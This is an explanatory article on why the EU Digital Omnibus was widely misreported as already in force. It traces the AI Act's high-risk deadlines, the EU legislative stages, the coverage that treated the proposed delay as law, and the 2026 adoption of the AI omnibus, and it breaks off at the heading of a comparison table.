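# The misconception that the EU Digital Omnibus is already in force

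## What the Digital Omnibus is, and when an EU law is in force

The Digital Omnibus is a package of bills that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify EU laws on artificial intelligence, data and privacy. Its best-known element is a delay to the rules for "high-risk" AI. The claim that the package is already in force is true only of the part on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The other part, which would change the rules on personal data, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, was still under negotiation in late 2026.

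People can easily be wrong about whether the Digital Omnibus is in force because two bills share that name and because "in force" has a narrower meaning in EU law than in ordinary speech.

### The AI Act and its original timetable

The delay concerns the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The large majority of systems pose little or no risk and fall in the lowest level. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. The next level down covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use only under strict duties on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness.

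An AI system can be high-risk because of what people use it for or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, such as sorting CVs for recruitment. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, including those on medical devices. An AI safety component in a product covered by one of these laws is high-risk if the product needs a third-party safety assessment. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

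Article 113 set the timetable, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces its original wording in *Article 113*. The Act was to apply from 2 August 2026, with exceptions. The bans applied from 2 February 2025, and the rules on general-purpose models and on national authorities applied from 2 August 2025. The duties for high-risk products under Annex I were to apply from 2 August 2027.

The exceptions do not include the high-risk uses in Annex III, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applied to them. The duties on a maker of recruitment software, for example, would begin automatically that day unless another law stopped them.

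### Why the Commission wanted a delay

The Commission explained its reasons for the bill in the memorandum to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Technical standards, guidance and other compliance tools for the high-risk rules were missing. Member states were also late in designating the authorities that would supervise the rules and the bodies that would assess systems before sale. The Commission argued that these gaps would raise costs for businesses and public authorities and slow innovation.

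The complaint about standards is well founded. A harmonised standard turns a broad legal requirement, such as robustness, into specifications that an engineer can check, and the law presumes that a company following the standard complies. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

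The states were already behind on their duties regarding authorities, because the Act's chapter on governance and its section on assessment bodies had applied since 2 August 2025. A company whose system needs an outside assessment cannot get one where no body is authorised to do it.

The Commission first proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of the support tools, rather than simply postponing it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. Once the Commission confirmed that the tools were available, the duties would begin six months later for Annex III systems and twelve months later for Annex I systems, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Several business groups had asked for a later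 date, but NGOs and citizens who answered the Commission's call for evidence disputed the need for one.

These reasons, however good, did not suspend any duties, because the original Article 113 had no exception for missing standards. A company that expected the duties to lapse because the standards were unfinished was relying on a link between the two that existed only in the Commission's draft.

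### Two bills under one name

In EU usage, an omnibus is a single bill that amends several laws at once. The "omnibus" in the November 2025 package consisted of two bills. The package also contained a data strategy and a proposal for European business wallets.

The AI omnibus is numbered COM(2025) 836, and its procedure number is 2025/0359(COD). The Commission's version would have amended the AI Act and Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 on civil aviation. The co-legislators, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU (where the member states' governments sit), later added the machinery regulation, (EU) 2023/1230.

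The data omnibus is COM(2025) 837, with the procedure number 2025/0360(COD), as the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* confirms. The two numbers are easy to mix up, because a single staff working document accompanies both bills and its number is SWD(2025) 836. The data omnibus reaches much further across the statute book. *Digital package*, an unofficial copy of the Commission's consultation file, gives the full list of laws in the bill's title. It would amend:

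- the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its counterpart for the EU's own institutions, Regulation (EU) 2018/1725;
- the ePrivacy Directive, which contains the cookie rules;
- the Data Act, on access to data and switching between cloud services;
- the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity and Directive (EU) 2022/2557 on the resilience of critical entities;
- Regulation (EU) 2018/1724, on the single digital gateway.

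It would also repeal four laws: the Data Governance Act, the Open Data Directive, the regulation on the free flow of non-personal data and the regulation on relations between platforms and businesses. The AI Act is on neither list. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, a summary of the data omnibus, calls the AI amendments a second, accompanying proposal.

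Parliament assigned the AI omnibus to its committees for the internal market and civil liberties, and the data omnibus to its committees for industry and civil liberties. Either bill could be adopted before the other, and adopting one did not adopt the other.

The official titles add to the confusion. The bill on AI has the short title "Digital Omnibus on AI", while the bill on data is just called "Digital Omnibus". Read strictly, the sentence "the Digital Omnibus is in force" therefore refers to the data bill, the one that is not law.

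### From proposal to application

Both bills follow the ordinary legislative procedure. Under Article 289 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (TFEU), this means that Parliament and the Council jointly adopt the law on a proposal from the Commission. Article 294 sets out the steps up to adoption, and Article 297 sets out the steps after it.

A *Commission proposal* is a draft that the Commission sends to the European Parliament and the Council, and may still change until the Council has acted. Companies can see from it what may change, but all their existing duties and deadlines stay the same. The Commission could not grant the delay by itself, and it acknowledged in the AI omnibus that changes to the AI Act must go through the ordinary legislative procedure.

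Next, Parliament and the Council each settle a *negotiating position*. In Parliament, a committee can adopt a report as its mandate, and the full chamber votes on that mandate only if enough members or another committee involved in the file ask for a vote (Del Monte, 2025, *Understanding trilogue*). Alternatively, the full chamber can amend the text itself, and its amendments become the mandate. The Council may agree a "general approach", which does not replace its formal position (Council of the EU, *The ordinary legislative procedure*). A company can then compare the two positions. A news report that Parliament has voted for a delay may refer only to this step, which instructs negotiators and does not change the law.

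The negotiators then meet in trilogues, informal talks between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. If they agree on a text, the result is a *provisional agreement*. The Treaties do not mention trilogues, but most EU legislation now depends on them. Del Monte counts 973 trilogue meetings in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term, when Parliament and the Council adopted 86% of proposals at first reading. Both institutions must still formally approve a provisional agreement, although people understandably mistake it for the law. Members of Parliament can in principle table amendments at this stage, and any amendment that passes sends the text back for negotiation with the Council. A provisional agreement is good evidence of what the law will contain, so a company can sensibly use it for planning, but it does not excuse the company from duties that already apply.

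*Adoption* requires the agreement of both co-legislators, Parliament and the Council. Under Article 294, Parliament adopts its position at first reading, and if the Council approves that position, the act is adopted in Parliament's wording. If the Council disagrees, the bill goes to a second reading and, if necessary, to a conciliation committee and a third reading. If the two still cannot agree, the bill fails. The first reading has no time limit, so the Treaty did not require the two institutions to finish the AI omnibus before the high-risk duties began. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council completed the adoption by approving it on 29 June. (The Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which does not match the dates in the act itself.) After adoption, a company knows the final content of the new law, but the old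 law still binds it.

The next step is *signature*, when the presidents of Parliament and the Council sign the act, which gives it the date in its title. Signing does not change a company's duties. The signed text of the AI omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still had blanks for its number and the date of its entry into force.

*Publication* fills in those blanks. The EU's Publications Office prints the act in the Official Journal, the Union's gazette, as Article 297 requires. The AI omnibus appeared there on 24 July as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026). Publication starts a countdown, so a company can then work out the exact day the law will change.

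*Entry into force* happens automatically on the date the law specifies or, if it specifies none, on the twentieth day after publication. From then on, the act is part of the law. The co-legislators chose the third day after publication for the AI omnibus, citing urgency because the AI Act's general date of application was days away. Under Article 288, a regulation is directly applicable in every member state, so unlike a directive, it needs no national legislation to take effect.

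*Application* is the point at which companies must obey a given duty. It can fall on the day of entry into force or years later, and different duties in one law can have different dates. Before its date arrives, a duty is already part of the law and companies can prepare for it, but no authority can penalise them for not meeting it.

The AI Act went through all of these steps. The dates up to publication come from European Sources Online, an information service on EU affairs, and the dates of application come from the original Article 113.

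| Step | AI Act | Duties on companies under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 2021 | None |
| Negotiating positions | Council 6 December 2022, Parliament 14 June 2023 | None |
| Provisional agreement | 9 December 2023 | None |
| Adoption | Parliament 13 March 2024, Council 21 May 2024 | None |
| Signature | 13 June 2024 | None |
| Publication | 12 July 2024 | None |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | None yet |
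| First application date | 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; AI literacy of staff |
| General application date | 2 August 2026 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, as first planned |
| Last application date | 2 August 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex I products, as first planned |

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the twentieth day after its publication, as it provided. The law firm Kennedys notes in *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* that none of the Act's requirements applied at that point. Under the original timetable, the high-risk duties were to apply to makers of recruitment software two years after entry into force, and to makers of surgical robots after three. The co-legislators encouraged providers of high-risk systems to comply voluntarily before then. Throughout this time the Act was in force, but companies did not yet have any high-risk duties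 to obey.

Even specialists confuse entry into force with application. In the text of its timeline, the Parliament's research service says that most of the Act's rules "come into force" on 2 August 2026. Those rules had already been in force for two years by then, and began to apply on that date.

A new law's date of application usually matters more to most companies than its date of entry into force. The reverse is true of an act that changes application dates, because the change takes effect when the act enters into force. The AI omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. Until then, a maker of recruitment software had a legal deadline of 2 August 2026, regardless of what the Commission had proposed or the negotiators had agreed. From 27 July, its deadline was 2 December 2027.

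## Coverage that treated the delay as settled

On 4 July 2025 a Bloomberg reporter asked the Commission when it would say yes or no to "stopping the clock" on the AI Act, meaning suspending its deadlines, as businesses and a few member states had been urging. "There is no stop the clock," the spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied, adding that there was no grace period and no pause. "We have legal deadlines established in the legal text," he explained, according to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). The co-legislators had adopted that text and the Commission had to enforce it. Foo's Reuters article, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*, gave the answer in much the same words.

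Regnier was describing the law as it stood, and he did not rule out an attempt to change it. In the same answer, he mentioned a simplification omnibus due later that year. Another reporter pointed out that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had told Politico that a decision on whether to delay the rules would come within a month, and Regnier did not contradict her. In early November, Regnier was still telling reporters that the Commission had made no final decision, according to Clarke's TechRepublic article *EU Considers Delaying Key AI Act Rules*.

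On 19 November the Commission proposed the delay. This was a political reversal, but the legal reason Regnier had given in July still held. The dates in the legal text had not changed, and the Commission could not change them alone. Much of the coverage missed this. Some outlets reported a proposal as a decision, some reported the provisional agreement of May 2026 as law, and some reported the proposal's terms as final.

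### The Euronews report

Romane Armangau's report for Euronews, published on the day of the proposal, has the word "delays" in its web address, but its headline now reads *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. Euronews marks the page as updated but does not explain what it changed. A copy from February 2026 already has the present headline. The mismatch proves little by itself, since TechRepublic's report also has "delayed" in its address and "Considers Delaying" in its headline.

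The current headline is correct, but the body is less accurate. Armangau opens by saying that the EU "is giving companies more time", then reports that the Commission "has officially announced" that some provisions "are set to be delayed". Armangau also writes that "the bill's provisions" will now apply in full to businesses using high-risk AI only from December 2027. This calls the AI Act a bill, although it had been in force for more than a year, and treats the Omnibus as law when it was still a proposal.

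The next paragraph contains the condition "If the Digital Omnibus is adopted", but applies it to a different subject, the use of restricted data in financial decisions. Armangau turns to the obstacles only near the end. The regulatory and public affairs director at the law firm Bird & Bird expects resistance from members of Parliament, and the article ends with a warning that the new rules "still need to be in place before the deadline of August 2026". The full article makes the position clear, but someone who stopped after four paragraphs would probably have concluded that the deadline had moved.

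### Proposals and votes reported as decisions

A smaller error appears only in the headline of a Reuters report, Mukherjee and Meijer (2025), *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech pushback*. In the body, the Commission "proposed" the delay, and the package "will still face debate and votes from European countries". The Indian newspaper that carried this text notes that everything except the headline is verbatim, so the headline may not be Reuters's own. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, an NGO, credits the headline to Reuters but placed its own, more accurate headline above the extract: *Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 in 'digital Omnibus' proposal*.

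"To delay" is ordinary headline shorthand for an intention, so that fault is minor. Using "EU" instead of "Commission" matters more, because readers cannot tell that only one of the three institutions involved has acted. The Greek newspaper To Vima quoted Reuters and ran nearly the same headline, *EU delays high risk AI rules to 2027 after tech pushback*, but dropped the "to", which presented the intention as an accomplished fact even though the article itself still used the word "plans".

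Other reports made the error in both the headline and the body. *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT, opens by stating that the high-risk rules "will be delayed". Three paragraphs later it mentions that the package "still requires approval from EU member states and the European Parliament". *EU scales back regulations on Big Tech* (2025), from the American news site Semafor, states that the package "will streamline rules on AI and privacy", and the only hint that none of this was law is the word "proposals" in the closing sentence.

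People who knew the procedure well made the same mistake. In a press release, the German AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2025) welcomed the package and looked forward to a quick agreement between the Council and Parliament. Its managing director, Daniel Abbou, called the omnibus a draft, but in his next sentence he praised the "Entscheidung" (decision) to extend the deadlines.

The problem returned in March 2026, when the Council and Parliament settled their negotiating positions. *EU countries agree to adopt stricter AI rules 16 months later* (2026), in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, reported the Council's position and said the rules "are not due to come into force until December 2027". Two paragraphs later, it added that the member states and Parliament "must still reach an agreement". The headline and opening were wrong because the rules remained due to apply in August 2026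 until the law changed.

Coverage of Parliament's vote later that month shows how omitting one word can produce the error. The heading of the press release, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, continues with the ambiguous words "delayed application", but the text is clear that the proposal "would delay the application of certain rules". CIO.com, a trade site for IT managers, quoted that sentence from "delay" onwards, leaving out "would", and wrote that members had "decided to" do it. Its headline, in the copy on longform.social, was *European Parliament delays implementation of parts of the EU AI Act* (2026).

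The CIO.com article is better than its headline, because most of the analysts in it tell companies to carry on as planned. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner pointed out that the high-risk obligations "as it stands, come into effect on August 2". But the article also includes a mistake that could have encouraged delay. Flavio Villanustre, a security executive at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, expected member states to write their own implementing legislation, which might push the real deadline even later than the one in the draft. The AI Act is a regulation, though, and only directives depend on national legislation in this way.

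Outright claims that the package was in force are rare. The clear example is GCN's *Europe retreats from elements of its flagship privacy and AI legislation* (2025), published on a technology news site a week after the proposal. A subheading reads, "The Digital Omnibus law has entered into effect across all the EU Member States". According to the text below it, the high-risk deadline is "now" extended to December 2027, and companies "will also no longer need to obtain cookie consent from users". The cookie claim concerns the data omnibus, so the later adoption of the AI part did not make it true.

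GCN's article has other errors. It gives the original deadline as March 2026 and the extension as 16 months, which would lead to July 2027, not December. It also contradicts its own subheading, since the last paragraph says that Parliament and the member states must approve the proposals "before becoming law". The main headline is vague rather than false. The failure is in the body and looks more like poor editing than a considered view of the law.

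### The May 2026 agreement reported as law

After negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, the mistake became easier to make and closer to the truth. Both co-legislators now backed the delay and had settled the dates, but they had not yet adopted them.

The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions* has the subheading "Bloc postpones new regulations" and opens by stating that the restrictions "will be delayed by more than a year" under the deal. The magazine never mentions that the deal was provisional or that votes remained, so both the headline and the body treat the delay as settled. The article took much of its material from other outlets, including a line from The Register that the bloc had "hit the regulatory equivalent of 'snooze for 16 months'", which also implies that the delay was already in place.

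Law firms have less excuse, since their clients may act on what they write. The title of Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Undergoes Significant Changes* (2026) presents the changes as already made, although the Act had not yet been amended. In the body, the firm wrote that the requirements due in August 2026 "will now apply from December 2027". It also told readers that the deal was not yet publicly available and that its account was based on the institutions' press releases.

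Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* is a milder case. The headline is fair, because the negotiators had agreed. But the firm opens by telling clients that businesses "will now have significantly more time to prepare", when the extra time was not yet law. Two sentences later, it calls the deal "still subject to formal adoption".

Two other firms reasonably treated the deal as likely to become law, but did not tell clients that it already was. Pinsent Masons wrote in *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* that the high-risk rules would take effect from late 2027 "if a new deal struck by legislators is adopted in the coming weeks". Proskauer's *EU AI Act Update* advised businesses to keep working to the existing deadlines "until the amendments are formally adopted".

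### The proposal's terms reported as final

*Digital omnibus on AI*, a note by the law firm CMS on the Commission's proposal, comes close to treating the proposal's contents as if nobody could amend them. The headline accurately says that the Commission "unveils" an approach, but the body refers to "the final Digital Omnibus on AI" and introduces the latest possible start dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, with the sentence "These backstop dates are now fixed".

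Both words can be read more generously in context. CMS used "final" while contrasting the published proposal with earlier expectations of a blanket one-year delay, so the word may mean only the version that the Commission released. "Fixed" comes straight after an account of the floating start date, which depended on a Commission decision, and the backstops were fixed by comparison. But CMS never explains in the note that Parliament and the Council must adopt the proposal. It writes that the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, "will now directly supervise" certain systems and that companies "benefit from clarity, extended timelines and fewer bureaucratic frictions". A client unfamiliar with EU procedure had no reason to take "fixed" in the narrow sense.

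The two dates survived the negotiations, but other terms in CMS's first note did not. CMS reported the changes in *The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI*, its note on the provisional agreement. The proposal would have given providers of generative AI already on the market until 2 February 2027 to mark synthetic content. The negotiators changed the deadline to 2 December 2026, so a company that had planned its marking work around the first note would have been two months late. The negotiators also restored a duty to register certain exempt systems, which the first note had described as removed.

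In *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025), SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, gives the same February date without a condition. It writes that the timeline "is being adjusted" and that the grace period "applies". It uses "proposes" elsewhere on the page and ends by noting that the bills now go to Parliament and the Council for adoption, so an attentive reader could correct the slip.

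### Coverage that got it right

Accurate reporting was available from the first day and did not require legal detail. *EU proposes softening AI and data privacy regulations* (Inayatullah, 2025), from a German broadcaster, kept to "proposes" and "proposals" in its headline and text. Jennifer Rankin's Guardian report, quoted by the blog Pixel Envy in *European Commission Proposes Sweeping Changes to A.I. And Privacy Policies*, introduced the package's effects with "If agreed, the changes would".

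The law firm Lewis Silkin wrote on 21 November 2025 that the package was "still in proposal form" and needed the approval of Parliament and the Council. The firm published *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) on 27 July, the day the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force.

The Irish firm William Fry gave the most useful advice. Its *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (December 2025) prints the existing wording of Article 113 next to the proposed wording, so clients can see which is law. Because it was unclear whether the omnibus would pass at all, the firm recommended that clients "continue working on high-risk AI compliance implementation".

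*EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, published by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, warned that if the negotiations ran past August 2026, authorities could technically enforce the high-risk duties in the meantime, and that it was unclear whether a later law would excuse breaches retroactively. It also warned that under the Commission's draft, the rules could start well before the backstop dates.

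Public corrections are harder to find. Shadow AI Watch, a small newsletter, published one in the spring of 2026, at a point when the talks appeared to have collapsed. It told readers who had adjusted their compliance timelines "based on our earlier coverage" that they "should readjust", because the original deadline was the only binding one.

### Whether companies stopped preparing

No one has measured how this coverage affected companies. No survey with a stated method and sample shows how many paused their work on the high-risk rules, or how many did so because of a misleading report rather than a bet that the delay would pass in time.

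The only available evidence of how companies responded is opinion. In the article on longform.social, Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research expected many companies to want to slow down and wait for the final rules. The consultant Yvette Schmitter worried about "a false sense of security". Doug Barbin, head of the compliance firm Schellman, warned that the original deadlines would still apply if negotiations continued past August, and that IT chiefs who had been "sitting on their hands" would be the most exposed. These people talk to affected companies, so their impressions are some evidence, but several of them earn their living from compliance and advisory work, and none estimated how many companies had stopped preparing.

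## The race to adopt the delay before 2 August 2026

Companies that put off their work on the high-risk rules were betting that Parliament and the Council would adopt the delay before 2 August 2026. The Commission had proposed it on 19 November 2025, 256 days before that date, and the two institutions took 250 days to adopt it.

### Early agreement on the dates

Parliament started slowly. It announced the proposal in plenary on 19 January 2026 and appointed its lead negotiators, Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, two days later, according to PPC Land's *Brussels AI Act talks collapse but the August 2026 deadline holds*. Almost all the political groups criticised the Commission's plans for data and AI and warned against weakening protections to please big technology companies, as Ermert reported in *Digital "Omnibus": European Parliament brakes Commission plans for data and AI*.

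The delay caused less trouble than the rest of the package. A Council draft of 23 January and a Parliament committee draft of 5 February both replaced the Commission's floating start date with its two backstop dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Roccia pointed out this overlap in *A view from Brussels*, but also described an illustrative timeline from Parliament officials, whose optimistic scenario had the law in place by late July.

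On 13 March the member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating mandate. Belgium, Germany and Greece added statements, according to the Council of the EU's *Summary Record Permanent Representatives Committee* (2026). Two of Parliament's committees adopted their position on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). The full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Talks with the Council began the same day, and the negotiators planned the last session for 28 April, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026).

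Both sides now supported the same dates for the high-risk rules. They still disagreed about how much time generative AI providers should get to start marking synthetic content, and about the details of a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake intimate images of real people. Their main disagreement was about AI inside regulated products.

### The failed trilogue of 28 April

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. Makers of products in Section A, such as toys and medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk duties as well as their sector's safety law. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, so the requirements for AI have to come through the sector's law instead. Parliament wanted to move products from Section A to Section B, and the Council resisted.

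In *AI Omnibus Trilogue Underway*, the law firm Ropes & Gray had thought a deal possible "as early as 28 April", but the session ended without one after 12 hours, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, backed looser rules for industrial AI, and that Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation". Brando Benifei, an Italian member of Parliament, objected that a complete shift would split one framework into "twelve separate compliance logics". McNamara, who was negotiating for Parliament, had also warned that the shift could amount to deregulation rather than simplification.

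The negotiators agreed on the dates for delaying the high-risk rules, but those dates could not become law while they argued over the rules for toys and machines. The delay and the product rules were in the same bill, and in a trilogue "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", as Oliver Belitz, a partner at Bird & Bird, wrote in an article for Conventus Law.

### From the May deal to publication

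The negotiators had set their next session for 13 May but reached a provisional agreement early on 7 May. Parliament got its way on machinery, which the agreement removed from the direct reach of the high-risk rules. For other products, such as medical devices and toys, the compromise lets the Commission limit the Act's duties where sector law already has similar ones, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence*.

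The ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May (Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026)). Parliament's committees backed it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026)).

The full chamber voted 423 to 57 in favour on 16 June, with 174 abstentions. Support had fallen by 146 votes since March. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported that the Patriots for Europe group refused to support the compromise and that many French liberals and Socialists abstained.

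The Council adopted the act on 29 June at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers in Luxembourg, as the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records. Ministers from any policy area can approve a text that the ambassadors have already cleared. The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

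### Six days to spare

By default, EU acts enter into force on the twentieth day after publication. The act was published on 24 July, so it would have entered into force on 13 August, eleven days after the high-risk duties were due to begin. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU avoided this by choosing the third day after publication, "as a matter of urgency" (recital 46).

Under the default rule, the act would have had to be published by 13 July, five days after signature, to be in force on 2 August. The three-day rule moved that deadline to 30 July. Publication came 16 days after signature, so the delay took effect in time only because of the urgency clause. Without the clause, the institutions could perhaps have moved faster and met the earlier deadline.

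People close to the file had expected the amendments to take effect only just in time. The timetable in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of conference slides from spring 2026, gave 1 August as the date of entry into force, one day before the deadline.

### Why the data omnibus fell behind

The two bills had started on the same day, but by June they had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The main reason was the August date. The Council of the EU said the co-legislators had given the AI part "utmost priority" because the high-risk rules were about to start. The data omnibus had no such deadline. If it stalls, the GDPR and the cookie rules continue to apply as before, whereas postponing the high-risk duties would have been much less useful once they had begun.

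The data bill also raises harder questions. Under one proposed change, pseudonymised data (data with names and other direct identifiers replaced) would not always count as personal data. The EU's data protection authorities objected that this went far beyond a technical amendment, according to the Jacques Delors Centre. Six member states, including France and Germany, opposed the planned single entry point for reporting cybersecurity incidents.

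At the end of March, when the AI trilogues were already under way, members of Parliament reportedly still disagreed about who should handle the data file and how. The civil liberties group Liberties expected serious discussion in Parliament to start only in May and autumn to be decisive.

### One firm on four dates

A firm that tentatively plans to launch CV-screening software in September 2026 needs to know when the duties begin, because such software is a high-risk use under Annex III.

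| Date | Latest step | Application date in law | What the firm could expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | Commission proposal, the day before | 2 August 2026 | A delay was possible, but its terms and timing were open |
| 8 May 2026 | Provisional agreement, the day before | 2 August 2026 | A delay to 2 December 2027 was likely, if the votes and publication came in time |
| 30 June 2026 | Adoption by the Council, the day before | 2 August 2026 | A delay was close to certain, with signature and publication outstanding |
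| 27 July 2026 | Entry into force | 2 December 2027 | Nothing was left to forecast |

The firm's prospects improved at each step, but the law changed only at the last one. The 30 June row is probably the most surprising, because both co-legislators had adopted the delay by then, yet the old date, 33 days away, was still binding. On 1 July the German law firm Heuking prematurely wrote in *AI Omnibus 2026* (2026) that the date for Annex III systems "is now 2 December 2027", although the same article explained that the regulation had yet to appear in the Official Journal.

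*The Digital AI Omnibus* (Angene, 2026), a note that the law firm DLA Piper kept updating, gave employers better guidance. On 29 April, the day after the failed trilogue, it advised organisations using AI in recruitment to keep preparing for 2 August 2026. On 22 June it described adoption and publication in July as "widely anticipated". It reported the Omnibus's entry into force only after that had happened.

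The delay could exempt this firm's software from the high-risk duties, not just postpone them by sixteen months. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, the duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before they took effect, unless its design later changes significantly. The omnibus moved the start of those duties, and therefore the cut-off, to December 2027. Software launched in September 2026 therefore "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely", as Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said of hiring systems in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" and thought it would encourage companies to launch risky systems early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

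### What a missed deadline would have meant

If the omnibus had not been in force on 2 August, the Annex III duties would have begun automatically. How much this mattered would have depended on how long after that date the omnibus entered into force.

If the act had been published on 24 July without the urgency clause, the duties would have applied from 2 to 12 August and then stopped. A firm that launched its CV software on 5 August would have had to comply fully for eight days, and then not again until December 2027 at the earliest. Nobody could have told the firm with confidence whether the later law would excuse non-compliance during those eight days, a problem CADE had raised soon after the proposal. If the talks had continued into the autumn under the Irish presidency, a September launch would have fallen under the old rules.

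Even without the delay, the exemption for existing systems would have let a firm already selling CV software in July 2026 keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties, provided it did not significantly change the design. The original wording was less clear about whether the exemption covered further copies of the same product, so the co-legislators specified in recital 39 that it depends on when the first unit was launched.

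Enforcement would also have been patchy. Some member states had not designated their authorities, which would have made it difficult to fine companies there. Without the missing standards, companies would have found it harder to demonstrate compliance, but they would still have had to comply. The shortage of outside assessment bodies would not have helped the CV firm, because biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that can need an outside assessment.

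Lawyers at the time did not tell clients to count on the delay. After the April breakdown, Belitz called 2 August the "hard wall" and wrote that companies which had paused compliance work in late 2025 "must restart now", although he thought it no longer realistic to start from zero and finish by August. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, Casovan called whether to stop planning on an extension "complicated", because the institutions agreed on so much, but concluded that the August date "still stands". Roccia had complained in February that developers, their customers and regulators all lacked legal certainty.

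Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that European companies that had prepared now faced "regulatory chaos". Kokalari wanted more time to finish before the high-risk rules began, which makes sense only if she took that date seriously. Neither politician offered companies a period of leniency, and the Commission's spokesperson had ruled one out in July 2025.

### The case that the delay was as good as law

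There is a respectable argument that a journalist who wrote in November 2025 that the deadline had moved to December 2027 was early rather than wrong, and that a company that believed it lost nothing. The argument is that the Commission, Parliament and the Council all wanted the delay and had more than eight months to pass it, and that no authority was going to punish a company for missing a date that everyone expected to move, especially while the standards were unfinished.

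The record supports the point about political will, but only from early 2026. In November 2025, Parliament had not taken a position, and its first reaction to the package was mostly hostile. By the end of March, both co-legislators clearly wanted a delay, and the fall in support between March and June never threatened the majority. But the argument leaves out the other measures they were voting on alongside the delay. They had agreed on the dates before the April session but ended it without a deal because of a dispute over products that had no bearing on CV software.

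The institutions had much less time to reach a deal than eight months suggests. The AI Act took 216 days to go from provisional agreement to publication, and at that speed the omnibus would have appeared in December 2026. The omnibus took 78 days, but even at that pace a deal reached after 13 May would have come into force too late. The institutions could probably have saved some days in July if necessary, so 13 May was not a strict cut-off. Soares put the likely limit at the start of June. Either way, the institutions might still have met the deadline after one more failed trilogue, but probably not after two.

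Nobody can test the claim about enforcement directly, because the deadline was never missed. Fines in August 2026 would plausibly have been rare. But the authorities were late in many member states, not all, so the risk would have varied by country, and a company selling across the EU could not have assumed the most lenient treatment everywhere. Expecting weak enforcement is also a poor basis for saying that a rule has changed, because companies that rely on it are still breaking the rule, even if they are unlikely to be caught.

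The argument that the delay would pass before August works as a forecast. It was reasonable in November 2025 but shaky on 29 April. Belitz was right to say that the postponement was no longer a safe planning assumption, even though the negotiators proved him too pessimistic eight days later. From 7 May the forecast was likely to hold, and after 29 June it was almost certain. A company could sensibly have scheduled its spending around it, as long as it kept a backup plan in case the vote or publication came late.

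A client who reads "The deadline is December 2027" has no reason to keep a fallback plan or ask which votes remain. That statement was false on 20 November 2025, 8 May 2026 and 30 June 2026, however likely the delay had become. It became true on 27 July 2026.

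## What is law now, and what is still a proposal

The December 2027 deadline is now law, but other parts of the Commission's draft were changed or removed before adoption. A company relying on a summary from November 2025 will have the high-risk dates almost right but several other duties wrong.

### The proposal and the law compared

The table compares the articles of the Commission's proposal with the text that the European Parliament and Council of the EU adopted.

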